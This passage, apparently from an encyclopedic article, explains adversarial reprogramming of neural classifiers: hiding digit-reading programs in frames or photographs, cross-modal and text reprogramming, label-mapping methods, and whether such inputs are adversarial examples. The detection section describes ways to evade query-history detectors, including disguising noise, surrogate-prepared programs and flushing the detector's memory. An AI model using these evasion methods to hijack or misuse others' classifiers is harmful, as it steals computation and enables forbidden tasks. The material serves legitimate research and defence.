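CIFAR-10 was harder, with an accuracy of 69.1%. That is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but Elsayed and colleagues compare it to what a fully connected network, a simple design not specialized for images, typically achieves.

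"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" shuffled the pixels of the digits to test whether reprogramming depends on the new images resembling ImageNet photographs. A shuffled digit has no strokes or edges, yet Inception V3 still reached 97.1% accuracy, and four of the six networks did better than on normal digits. The classifier's knowledge of what objects look like therefore cannot fully explain why reprogramming works.

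Training on ImageNet nevertheless seemed to matter. With random weights, Inception V3 reached only 45.4% on normal digits, and four other networks stayed below 20%. Only ResNet V2 50 did well with random weights, reaching 93.3%, compared with 95.0% when trained. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that random networks might fail for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights, which would make a good program hard to find even if one exists.

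They also tried a version of Inception V3 that its developers had trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. It reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, almost the same as the ordinary version. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to photographs from its original task, whereas a program can be large and surrounds images from another task.

### Why a linear model is immune

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Reprogramming needs the opposite property. Elsayed and colleagues show this with a linear model whose input consists of the new task's data x and the program θ. Its score is

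v_x · x + v_θ · θ,

where v_x and v_θ are fixed weights. The second term is the same for every x. The program can therefore raise or lower all the scores for a label, which makes the label more or less common, but it cannot change how the model processes x.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 4 and 7, and the new task is to answer "yes" only to 4. In a linear model, the score for 4 is always halfway between the scores for 1 and 7, so no cut-off can separate it from both, whatever the program adds.

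Now take a small network with two ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

score = max(0, x + θ₁) − 2 · max(0, x + θ₂).

The network outputs "yes" if the score is above 1. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, the scores for 1, 4 and 7 are −1, −4 and −7, so the output is always "no". With θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = −4, the scores are 0, 3 and 0, and the network solves the task. Its weights are still 1 and −2, but the program has changed the point at which each unit switches on, which changes the network's response to x.

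### A program inside a photograph

A digit in a frame of coloured noise is easy to notice. Elsayed and colleagues first made the program less visible by shrinking the frame or by limiting its L∞ norm to a small percentage of the pixel range. Reprogramming still worked, though the smaller frames lowered the accuracy. They then hid both the digit and the program inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph, in four steps:

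1. Shuffle the positions of the pixels, using the same order for every digit, so that nobody can recognise the digit.
2. Add the program at the positions that the digit does not occupy.
3. Multiply the result by a small number α, which limits how far any pixel can change.
4. Add this faint pattern to the photograph and clip any values outside the valid range.

In symbols, with s for the shuffling,

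X_adv = clip(photograph + α · tanh(s(X̃) + W ⊙ s(M))).

The photograph is the same for every digit. The attacker trains W with the same loss as before, and the classifier's output still depends on which digit the faint pattern contains. Inception V3 classified the hidden digits successfully, though less accurately than framed ones. Unlike a framed digit, the combined image looks like the original photograph, a normal ImageNet scene. This difference is relevant to whether the image is an adversarial example.

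### When reprogramming fails

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021, last revised 2023), Zheng, Feng and colleagues first tried to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to read Arabic ones. The two tasks are similar, and the labels had the same meanings, with the Chinese character for one standing for 1. To their surprise, the reprogrammed network was right only 19.1% of the time.

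In their explanation, a small program δ changes the average loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the program, averaged over all images. If each value of δ can range from −1 to 1, the best choice is δ = −sign(g), which lowers the average loss by about ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. This is the sign rule of the fast gradient method, applied to a gradient averaged over many images.

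A large average requires that the images pull the program in compatible directions. Zheng and colleagues measure this by the gradient alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁),

which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the program has two values and there are two images. If their gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0) and r is 3/4. If they are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the average is zero, so r is 0 and no small change to the program helps both images. Gradients that concern different pixels, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), do not conflict, and r is then 1.

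The linear approximation is consistent with the argument that a linear model cannot be reprogrammed. In a linear classifier with two labels, the gradients with respect to the program point in exactly opposite directions for images of the two classes, so they tend to cancel. In a deep network, the gradients can differ from image to image in ways that are more useful for reprogramming.

Zheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. These are the results for AlexNet, with the alignment measured after they had trained the program:

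| Original task | New task | Accuracy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | 90.1% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 11.3% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| None (random weights) | Arabic digits | 20.5% | 6.0% |
| None (random weights) | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 6.4% |

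Across all 14 combinations, the correlation between accuracy and this alignment was 0.98. The size of the frame mattered less. Shrinking the area available to the program from 224 to 64 pixels on each side reduced AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits from 90.1% to 76.5%. The classifier's accuracy on the new task before any program was applied was usually about 10% and did not predict success.

The alignment is better for describing the results of reprogramming than for predicting them. When measured before training, it was not significantly correlated with accuracy. The two networks trained on Chinese digits had by far the highest values at that stage, about 92%, but reprogramming them to read Arabic digits failed. Before training, a network tends to give almost all the new images the same few labels, so their gradients are not informative. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming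 Revisited*, object that a correlation between accuracy and the alignment after reprogramming is unsurprising, and that it is unclear how anyone could use the alignment to predict success.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that similarity between the tasks does not help. Their results show that similar tasks with matching labels are not enough, but the networks also differed in their training data. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, while the Chinese digits dataset has only 7,000. They suggest that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple. A fair test of similarity would therefore have to keep the complexity of the original task the same.

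### Proofs for random networks

Englert and Lazić gave the first proofs about when reprogramming is possible. They study networks with two layers,

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x),

where the weights wⱼ and aⱼ are random and the sign of N(x) is the output. The new task has two classes. Each class has a template, a pattern of black and white pixels, and one template is the negative of the other. To produce an input, one takes a template and flips each pixel with a probability somewhat below one half. If this probability is 0.4, for instance, each pixel has a 60% chance of matching its template.

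The proof sorts the network's units into helpful and unhelpful ones. When the input equals one of the templates, each unit either stays at zero or pushes the output towards the right sign if it is helpful and the wrong sign if it is unhelpful. The program leaves the helpful units alone and lowers the input of each unhelpful unit by a fixed amount so that it contributes less, as in the example with two ReLU units.

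The attacker can only change the network's input, so one program has to produce the desired shift in every unit at once. This gives one equation per unit, with one unknown per input value. If the network has no more units than input values, a solution exists with probability 1. Englert and Lazić prove that the expected accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of input values grows, provided the size of the network, the brightness of the patterns and the amount of noise stay within certain limits.

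They also prove that training can make reprogramming impossible. If a two-layer network trains for long enough on data whose two classes are separated in a particularly clean way, each unit ends up at zero or pointing in one of only two directions. For new tasks whose templates point the wrong way relative to these directions, every program has an accuracy of at most

1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ²c²),

where d is the number of input values, τ is how far the flipping probability lies below one half, and c is the cosine of the angle between the template and the difference of the two directions. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.3, the limit is practically 50%, no better than guessing. Whichever label mapping the attacker fixes in advance, some tasks have this problem. Englert and Lazić left it to later work to check whether long training has the same effect in practice.

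Englert and Lazić experimented on the random deep networks that Elsayed and colleagues had mostly failed to reprogram. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values passing through them using a recorded mean and variance. In an untrained network, these default to 0 and 1, so the layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 noise images through each network to record realistic values, and then kept the network fixed. They also laid the digit over the program instead of framing it, with the digit contributing about 4.6% of the mixture. Five of the six random networks then each classified between 88.8% and 91.8% of MNIST digits correctly, and the sixth, ResNet-152V2, reached 72.0%.

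These figures support the suggestion that poor scaling caused much of the earlier failure. Part of the improvement may come from the overlay, which generally worked better than the frame. At least for simple tasks such as reading digits, a network can be reprogrammed without having learned any original task.

### Later theory

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, look at the question through the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the trainable parts. If two inputs respond almost identically, training can hardly give them different answers, and the smallest eigenvalue λ of the table is close to zero. Chung and colleagues prove that the error on the training data is at most proportional to

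σ / (σ + λ),

where σ is a constant that stabilises the training. With σ = 1, this factor is 0.8 for λ = 0.25 and 0.1 for λ = 9. They also link λ to the original network, to explain why networks that are better at their original task often reprogram better. Their results assume very wide networks, and the bound is on training error, so they cannot settle how a particular ImageNet classifier will perform on new images.

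Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, analyse the functions around the classifier without making assumptions about how it works inside. On a given set of new inputs, the input function determines which patterns of original labels the classifier can produce, and the label mapping determines how the attacker can translate them. If the classifier can produce at most 20 patterns on a set of inputs, and the attacker can translate each in at most 4 ways, at most 80 patterns of answers are possible. With fewer possible patterns, the attacker needs fewer training examples to find a program close to the best available.

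Ye and colleagues also identify two reasons why even the best program may fall short. First, the original labels may not preserve the information that the new task needs. If the classifier labels pictures of three squares and pictures of four squares as "white shark", no label mapping can distinguish them. Second, the labels may preserve that information, but the mappings the attacker is permitted to use may not include the right one, which is a reason to learn the mapping as well as the program.

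### Text, DNA and other inputs

Reprogramming a text classifier needs a different kind of program, because a small number can't be added to a word. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) learned a table that replaces each word or letter of the new task's input with one from the original task's vocabulary. The replacement also depends on the neighbouring words or letters in the input. In one experiment, they reprogrammed question-topic classifiers to classify surnames by origin. The table turns "Murphy" into a string that includes "world", "city" and "university". The classifier labels this string "location", which the label mapping translates into "Scottish".

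Programs trained with access to the classifier's weights reached between 97.0% and 99.7% on this task for three types of network. Programs trained without that access, using a reward for each correct answer, reached between 81.0% and 93.5%. A one-layer network with the same view of neighbouring letters, trained from scratch, reached only 71.5%, so the original classifier contributed substantially to the programs' accuracy.

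The new task can even involve a different kind of data. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, turned each word of a text, or each base of a DNA sequence, into a small learned patch of colour and arranged the patches into an image for an ImageNet classifier. A Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 95.3% accuracy at finding splice junctions, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, compared with 93.3% for the best network the researchers trained from scratch. When they hid the patches in a photograph, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range, accuracy fell only slightly on splice junctions, to 95.1%, but dropped from 82.6% to 76.6% on another DNA task.

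Vision Transformers with random weights did well on sentiment and topic classification, where counting certain words is often enough, but much worse than trained ones on DNA classification, where the order of the bases matters. This suggests that training matters more when the new task is harder, which qualifies the results for random networks on MNIST.

Many researchers now drop the word "adversarial" and treat model reprogramming as an efficient way to reuse a network, especially when they have little data for the new task. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups the method with prompt tuning, which learns an addition to a model's input, and prompt instruction, in which a user describes the task to a language model in words.

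## Whether a reprogramming input is an adversarial example

Elsayed and colleagues call the images they feed to a reprogrammed classifier "adversarial images". They also quote the definition by intent, which requires an attempt to cause a mistake. But someone who puts a handwritten 3 inside a learned frame wants the right answer, 3. The paper presents reprogramming as a new class of attack and does not argue that each framed digit is an adversarial example. In their survey *Security Matters*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) place reprogramming under "derived topics" and remark that "reprogramming task" is a more precise name than "adversarial task".

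Neither paper argues the point step by step, so this section reconstructs both sides from the definitions. The clearest test case is a pair of label sets that share no labels, such as ImageNet's classes and the ten digits.

### The case for inclusion

The argument for calling a framed digit an adversarial example has three premises:

1. An adversarial example is an input that someone designed to make a classifier err.
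2. A reprogrammer designs inputs to make a classifier do something its owner did not intend.
3. A classifier that does something its owner did not intend has erred.

The first premise is the definition by intent, which allows a large and visible frame. The second premise is true of the spammer who uses a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, but not of someone who reprograms their own network.

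The third premise is mistaken because an unintended use is not the same as an incorrect output. If someone steals the password to a photo-labelling service and sorts their holiday pictures with it, the owner did not intend that use, but every label may be correct. A paying customer may also use the service as the owner intended, by submitting a photograph of a panda, and receive the incorrect label "gibbon".

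The argument would probably still fail if a defender narrowed its premise to outputs that the owner did not intend for a given input, the standard OpenAI's post applied to the Pong agent. The owner of an ImageNet classifier probably had no intention about which label a framed 3 should get. The owner may object to people using the classifier to read digits, but that is an objection to the use rather than to the label the classifier gives.

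Another way to repair the definition is to look for the error in the pattern of outputs. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, present a tool that searches for image overlays by trial and selection, without access to the classifier's weights. They used it to make a "not safe for work" image classifier sort faces by demographic group. They attribute this to classifiers learning properties of images that their task does not require. If the provider had promised that outputs would not depend on a person's demographic group, this dependence would be a fault even if no single output were wrong.

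That version of the argument works only for classifiers with such a requirement, and the fault lies in the classifier's behaviour over many inputs. Cerreta and Costa distinguish their method from adversarial examples on similar grounds. They write that earlier attacks of this type are meant to make a classifier misclassify individual inputs, whereas theirs exploits differences across a population.

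One could also drop the requirement of a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues at one point restate their definition as examples that an adversary constructs intending to cause harm. Stolen computation is a harm, so the spammer's images would qualify. But so would holiday pictures that someone used a stolen password to sort, even though they are ordinary photographs with correct labels.

### The case against inclusion

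The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. A classifier makes a mistake only if its output differs from the input's correct label.
2. A digit in a patterned frame has no correct label among ImageNet's classes.
3. No output for it is therefore a mistake, and nobody can design it to cause one.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a mistake when no label is correct. One can say that the question of a mistake doesn't arise, or that every label is wrong. A multiple-choice question with only false options has the same ambiguity, since every option is false but an examiner could not fairly deduct marks for choosing one. Petersen and Zech's definition excludes inputs that no label fits, while Meng and Chen's counts any label for them as an error, so the argument succeeds under only one of the two definitions.

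A better argument for exclusion is that the frame serves only to replace one false label with another that the attacker can interpret. A digit on a plain black background already gets a false ImageNet label.

Targeted attackers sometimes need a specific label too. An intruder trying to fool a face recognition system needs it to label him as an employee, and being mistaken for another stranger doesn't help him. But his label has to be false, because a real employee would need no attack. A reprogrammer can use a correct label just as well. If ImageNet had a class called "three", the reprogrammer could use it for framed 3s instead of "white shark". The false label is a side effect, so the framed digit falls outside the definition by intent even if "white shark" counts as a wrong label.

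The definition would be very broad if submitting an input while foreseeing a false label counted as designing the input to cause that label. It would then include a page of sheet music that someone uploads to an ImageNet classifier out of curiosity, knowing that no label fits.

### Confident labels for images of nothing

Researchers have treated labels for unrecognisable inputs as failures since at least 2014. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced unrecognisable images with an evolutionary algorithm. At each step, the algorithm randomly altered an existing image and kept the result if a network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had received.

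One way of encoding an image changed each pixel independently, which produced something like television static. The other used a small formula to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tended to produce regular patterns. A network trained on MNIST labelled images of static as digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static, and its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. With regular patterns, its median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

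Many patterns contained a few features of the class. The "starfish" image, for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People who did not know the label would not have recognised the object.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "fooling images" for images that a classifier labels confidently although no label is correct, and they treat the labels as false positives. Their work suggests that a classifier can still be wrong to be confident about such an image. If it gave each ImageNet class a probability of about 0.1%, it would still have to output one class, but few people would say that the image had fooled it. Training an adversarial program raises the probability of the chosen label, so a framed digit that the classifier labels with high confidence is also a fooling image for the original task.

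This supports the claim that the classifier errs on framed digits, but the purpose is different. Nguyen and colleagues wanted classifiers to give false labels with high confidence, whereas a reprogrammer only needs the intended label to rank first, even if its probability is 2%.

### If the classifier could abstain

Those who count reprogramming inputs as adversarial examples can also argue that a good classifier would abstain, so the correct response to a framed digit would be "none of these" and "white shark" would be an error. But standard ImageNet classifiers have no such output. The argument is therefore a criticism of the label set for lacking a useful option, and it applies equally to every input that fits none of the labels, whether or not the input contains a program.

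Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to a network, retrained it, evolved new images against it and repeated the process. The retrained MNIST networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm kept producing new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds.

Suppose, though, that a classifier rejected most digits in frames. Rejection would then be the correct output for each framed digit, and the attacker would have to design the frame to avoid it. The input would meet the definition because the attacker would intend to cause a mistake, even if only as a means to another goal. The same picture can therefore be an adversarial example for a classifier that can abstain but not for one that can't.

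Even this has an exception, because an attacker could use the rejection as an answer. An attacker who wanted to sort digits into odd and even could let "ostrich" stand for odd and "none of these" for even. Whenever the classifier correctly reported an even digit, its output would also be correct for the original task.

### A digit hidden in a photograph

The argument that reprogramming inputs are not adversarial examples applies only if the input has no correct label. It fails for the version in which Elsayed and colleagues hide the digit and the program inside an ImageNet photograph, because the photograph has a correct label.

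Suppose the photograph shows a hen and the label "hen" stands for 8. The faint pattern doesn't change what people see, so the correct label is "hen" whichever digit the attacker hides. A perfect program produces ten different outputs for the ten digits, and at most one of them can be correct. If each digit is equally common, at least 90% of the outputs are errors. If the photograph shows a teapot and all ten labels are animals, every output is an error.

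The attacker may not care about these errors but can't avoid them. The photograph has only one correct label here, which can't represent ten different digits. To read the digits, the attacker must therefore make the classifier mislabel the photograph.

For the 8 hidden in the picture of the hen, the classifier outputs "hen", which is correct in the original task and means 8 in the new one. The attacker got the intended output, so this is not one of the failed attacks that Goodfellow's definition includes. The same program in the same photograph can thus produce adversarial examples for the other nine digits but not for the 8.

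The following verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not statements by the researchers who proposed them:

| Definition | Framed digit | Hidden digit with an output other than the photograph's label |
|---|---|---|
| Someone designed the input to cause a mistake | No, if the false label is only a side effect | Yes, because the mistake is a necessary means |
| The output differs from the output for a nearby original, as in the survey by Li and colleagues | No, because there is no nearby original | Yes, if the classifier labelled the photograph correctly |
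| The output differs from the input's own correct label | Depends on how the definition treats inputs that no label fits | Yes |

The two experiments by Cerreta and Costa also differ in whether the inputs have a correct label. In one, they made a digit classifier distinguish letters, which have no correct label among the digits. In the other, they gave faces to a "not safe for work" classifier, where the correct label for an ordinary portrait is "safe". If the attacker reads the final label and "not safe" stands for one demographic group, the classifier mislabels every ordinary portrait it assigns to that group.

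### Three differences from ordinary attacks

Elsayed and colleagues point to three differences between reprogramming and standard adversarial attacks to explain why adversarial training gave little protection against reprogramming. A program can be large, the data come from another task, and the attacker wants to give the network a new use rather than cause a specific mistake.

The definition by intent does not limit the size of the perturbation or require an input from the original task, so only the difference in goal bears directly on it. The other two differences are also smaller for a digit hidden in an ImageNet photograph, because the perturbation is small and the photograph comes from the original task. Elsayed and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network only on framed digits, so their result does not show whether such training would protect against hidden ones.

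A program also has a different goal from other perturbations that work on many images. The adversarial patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" pushes every image towards that one label, whereas a program has to produce different labels for different digits. This is why Elsayed and colleagues write that they seek a specific "functionality" rather than a fixed output.

### Parasitic computing and weird machines

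Elsayed and colleagues compare reprogramming with two older ideas from computer security. One is parasitic computing, in which someone makes other people's computers solve a problem by exploiting the rules of network communication. Suppose, for instance, that a computer answers a message only if the numbers in it add up to a stated total. Someone could send it a guess at a sum and learn whether the guess was right by seeing whether it answers. The computer would be doing the sender's calculation while following its own rules correctly.

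A weird machine arises when crafted input makes software carry out computations outside its specification. For example, an attacker may overflow a region of memory so that the computer runs existing fragments of code in an order the programmer never planned. Elsayed and colleagues note that reprogramming is more limited, because the attacker does not gain access to the host computer. Unlike parasitic computing, reprogramming does not focus on communication protocols.

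The comparisons help separate misuse from malfunction, although Elsayed and colleagues do not use them for this purpose. A framed digit resembles parasitic computing, because the classifier labels it as it would any image, and its task does not specify what label a digit should get. A digit hidden in a photograph is closer to a weird machine, because the classifier is supposed to name the object in the photograph and most of its outputs name something else.

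Cerreta and Costa also compare the attacker to a "free rider" on the victim's resources, and the classifier to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into acting on their behalf. Both comparisons can hold without an incorrect label. They add that the attacker can shift responsibility for a forbidden task onto the system's owner.

### The same image in different hands

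The role of intent is easier to see if the image, the classifier and the output stay the same and only the circumstances change. For example, an ImageNet classifier might label an image of a 3 inside a reprogramming frame "white shark", where this label stands for 3.

A classifier's owner may be the one who reprograms it. A hospital with few labelled scans, for example, might reprogram its own network instead of training a new one. The owner intends this use, and nobody steals anything. *ReproMIA* (2026) defines reprogramming without mentioning an attacker, but then uses it for attacks that reveal whether a record was in a model's training data, so the neutral definition covers hostile uses too.

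In the next case, a customer runs the same program on someone else's classifier, paying for each query, and the provider agrees to the new task. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* studies this kind of adaptation for models available only as a service.

Finally, an attacker runs the program to steal computation. The provider now bears a cost it did not agree to, but the label "white shark" is as accurate as before. A customer might also pay in full and still use the classifier for a task that the provider forbids on ethical grounds. Elsayed and colleagues consider such misuse a major danger beyond theft.

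An image can be an ordinary adversarial example whether or not the classifier's owner permitted the attack. If a company hires someone to test its classifier, and the tester perturbs a panda image until the output is "gibbon", the image is still an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues likewise used trained weights from a public library, so their experiments stole nothing from a photo service. Counting a framed digit as an adversarial example only when someone uses it without permission would add a condition that does not apply to the panda.

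However, the owner's purpose can affect whether an input is an adversarial example. Suppose the owner submits the framed 3 to find out whether the classifier will confidently label something outside its label set. The owner now wants a false label, so the same image meets the definition by intent. Intent therefore affects the kind of input when it concerns the mistake, but only the kind of act when it concerns permission, payment or the use of the answer.

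*Neural Network Reprogrammability* supports this separation on technical grounds. It describes sensitivity to small input changes, which researchers usually regard as a weakness, as the property that makes useful reprogramming possible. An owner, a customer or a thief can use the same property.

### Detection from stored queries

To stop unauthorised reprogramming, a provider can look at a user's past queries instead of judging each image separately. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming*, tested this against attackers who can't see the classifier's weights and therefore need many similar queries to estimate the gradient.

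The detector stores each user's queries and converts them into short lists of numbers, so that similar images should end up close together. It then measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 nearest stored queries. If the distance is below a threshold, the detector flags an attack and the provider can block the account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

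The table shows results for AlexNet reprogrammed to grade eye disease in pictures of retinas. After each detection, the detector clears its memory and needs 51 new queries before it can flag another attack. The last column gives detections as a share of the maximum possible with this reset.

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy on the new task | Detections | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 134,400 | 79.25% | 2,266 | 85.99% |
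| With weak noise to disguise the queries | 134,400 | 19.79% | 1,230 | 46.67% |
| With strong noise | 134,400 | 8.71% | 0 | 0% |
| Prepared on a surrogate classifier, then adjusted | 14,400 | 79.96% | 208 | 73.67% |

Strong noise hid the attack but also ruined the program. Preparing the program on a surrogate worked much better, because it kept the accuracy with about a ninth of the queries. Even then, the attacker would have triggered 208 detections and might have needed as many new accounts. Attackers could also send random images to push their earlier queries out of the detector's memory. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,000 if the memory held 10,000 queries, even in the case with the fewest detections.

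The experiments assume unlimited memory, which no real provider has. The false-positive rate may also be higher in practice, since retina pictures resemble one another more than ImageNet photographs do, and an honest customer might submit thousands of them. The detector works best against someone who is still developing a program, but an attacker with a copy of the provider's network could develop one without sending any queries.

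The results show that a provider can use query histories to detect reprogramming, a threat that adversarial training hardly reduced. They are weaker evidence that reprogramming inputs are a separate category, because other researchers had designed the detector for ordinary attacks on single images. Both kinds of attacker send many similar queries when they have to estimate a gradient. A customer who reprograms the classifier with permission may do the same, so a provider that allows reprogramming would have to exempt that customer's account.

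## Reprogramming between related label sets

A handwritten digit in a frame has no correct ImageNet label, but a photograph of a dog in the same frame does. Many new tasks have inputs with correct ImageNet labels, because they involve animals, vehicles or food that ImageNet also covers. Whether the classifier makes a mistake on such an input depends on the label mapping. A user can map either "basenji" or "bucket" to "dog" and train a program that makes the classifier give that label to a photograph of a basenji, but only "bucket" would be a mistake.

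### Ways to choose a label mapping

The simplest method is to pair labels arbitrarily. Elsayed and colleagues assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and other researchers draw the labels at random.

Frequency mapping pairs each new class with the label that the classifier most often gives to that class's pictures. To find these labels before training a program, the user puts an empty frame around the new pictures, runs the classifier and counts the labels it gives. No label can be used twice, which can force a poor choice. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CIFAR-10, where "moving van" would be the best label for "automobile" but is already paired with "truck".

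The counts also go out of date, because the program changes the classifier's outputs during training. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, recounted the labels for a set of flower photographs after training, and several flowers had a new best match. Their iterative mapping therefore repeats the count and updates the pairs before each pass through the training data, until the pairs stop changing much.

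A user can also pair labels by meaning. *AutoVP* (2023) describes a mapping that uses CLIP's text encoder to turn each label's name into a list of numbers. The mapping then pairs each new label with the original label whose list is most similar, without using the pictures.

Cai and colleagues drop the requirement that each new label be matched to a single original label. Their Bayesian-guided mapping is a matrix with a weight for each pair of original and new labels, so all the dog breeds can contribute to a prediction of "dog".

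### A mapping matrix by hand

Suppose a user wants to tell cats from dogs and has 50 training pictures of each. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier in this example has only five labels. For an original label a and a new label b, the user first calculates

r(a, b) = n(a, b) / (n(a) + λ),

where n(a, b) is the number of pictures of class b that received the label a, and n(a) is the number of all pictures that received it. The constant λ, which Cai and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero. (Their full formula contains another constant, which cancels in the next step.) The user then divides each r by the sum of its column, so that the weights for each new label add up to one.

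| Output label | Cats | Dogs | r for cat | r for dog | Weight for cat | Weight for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 36 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.029 |
| Egyptian cat | 9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.437 | 0 |
| Basenji | 4 | 20 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.078 | 0.305 |
| Whippet | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.362 |
| Bucket | 1 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.049 | 0.305 |

For "tabby" and "cat", r is 36/40, or 0.9. The column sums to 2.06, which gives a weight of 0.437.

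Suppose the classifier is then given a new picture of a dog, and its logits for the five labels, in the order of the table, are 5, 0, 4, 4 and 1. The weighted sums of these logits are about 2.5 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog", so the prediction is "dog". Frequency mapping would have used only the logits for "tabby" (5) and "basenji" (4), and so would have predicted "cat".

The classifier labels this picture "tabby" under both mappings, which is a mistake in the original task. The matrix still produces the correct answer from this wrong label. "Bucket" also counts as much towards "dog" as "basenji" does, only because the classifier gave that label mostly to dogs in these invented counts.

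Cai and colleagues also describe a variant, BLM+, that builds the matrix by adding up the probabilities the classifier assigns to each picture's highest-ranked labels, instead of counting one label per picture.

### The one-pass method of 2026

In September 2026, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, proposed using all of the classifier's scores and postponing the program, or leaving it out. Their method runs the classifier once on each training picture. For each new class c it records the average list of scores, μ_c, and the share of pictures in that class, π_c. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the scores vary together among pictures of the same class. A new picture with scores z then receives, for each class, the value

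g_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

and the answer is the class with the highest value.

If there is a single score z, cats average 2, dogs average 6, the variance is 4 and both classes are equally common, the values are 0.5z − 0.5 for cats and 1.5z − 4.5 for dogs, ignoring the shared last term. These are equal at z = 4, halfway between the averages. With 1,000 scores, Σ also shows which differences are large compared with the ordinary variation within a class. The estimate of Σ can be unreliable when there are few pictures, so Li and colleagues blend it with a simpler matrix that ignores correlations.

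The method needs every score, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only the top label.

### Accuracy by mapping method

Chen and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested their methods on many of the same datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, with the new pictures in a frame. "Learned layer" means an extra layer that learns the mapping by gradient descent together with the program. All the methods except the one-pass method use a trained program.

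| New task | Random | Frequency | Iterative | Bayesian | BLM+ | Learned layer | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds (OxfordPets) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 44.4 | 50.1 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 | 60.7 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
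| House numbers (SVHN) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 | 50.8 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 27.2 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.7 |

Chen and colleagues note that OxfordPets has the label set most similar to ImageNet's, and both include breeds such as beagles and boxers. Replacing a random mapping with a frequency mapping raised accuracy on OxfordPets by 53.6 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on traffic signs, which have a similar number of classes (43, against 37 breeds). An arbitrary mapping therefore seems to reduce accuracy most when the classifier already has suitable labels, possibly because the program must then override strong and mostly correct responses.

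CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this explanation well. Its animals and vehicles also overlap with ImageNet, yet a random mapping lowered accuracy on it by only 2.7 points. Its small number of classes, ten, may matter, and so may the size of its pictures. A CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 input, which leaves almost the whole image for the program. Nobody varied the relatedness of the labels while keeping these factors constant, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

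The one-pass results show how much the mapping and the program each contribute. On cat and dog breeds, the method did better without a trained program than every other method did with one. On house numbers, however, it did much worse without a trained program than a random mapping did with one. Twenty passes of program training raised its accuracy on house numbers from 50.8% to 72.9% but left its accuracy on breeds almost unchanged, at 76.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be weaker when the new labels differ greatly from the original ones.

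An experiment by Cai and colleagues also supports this. When they calculated the matrix only once, at the start of training, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on breeds and by 9.9 points on house numbers. For breeds, the classifier's first outputs were already a good guide to the final mapping.

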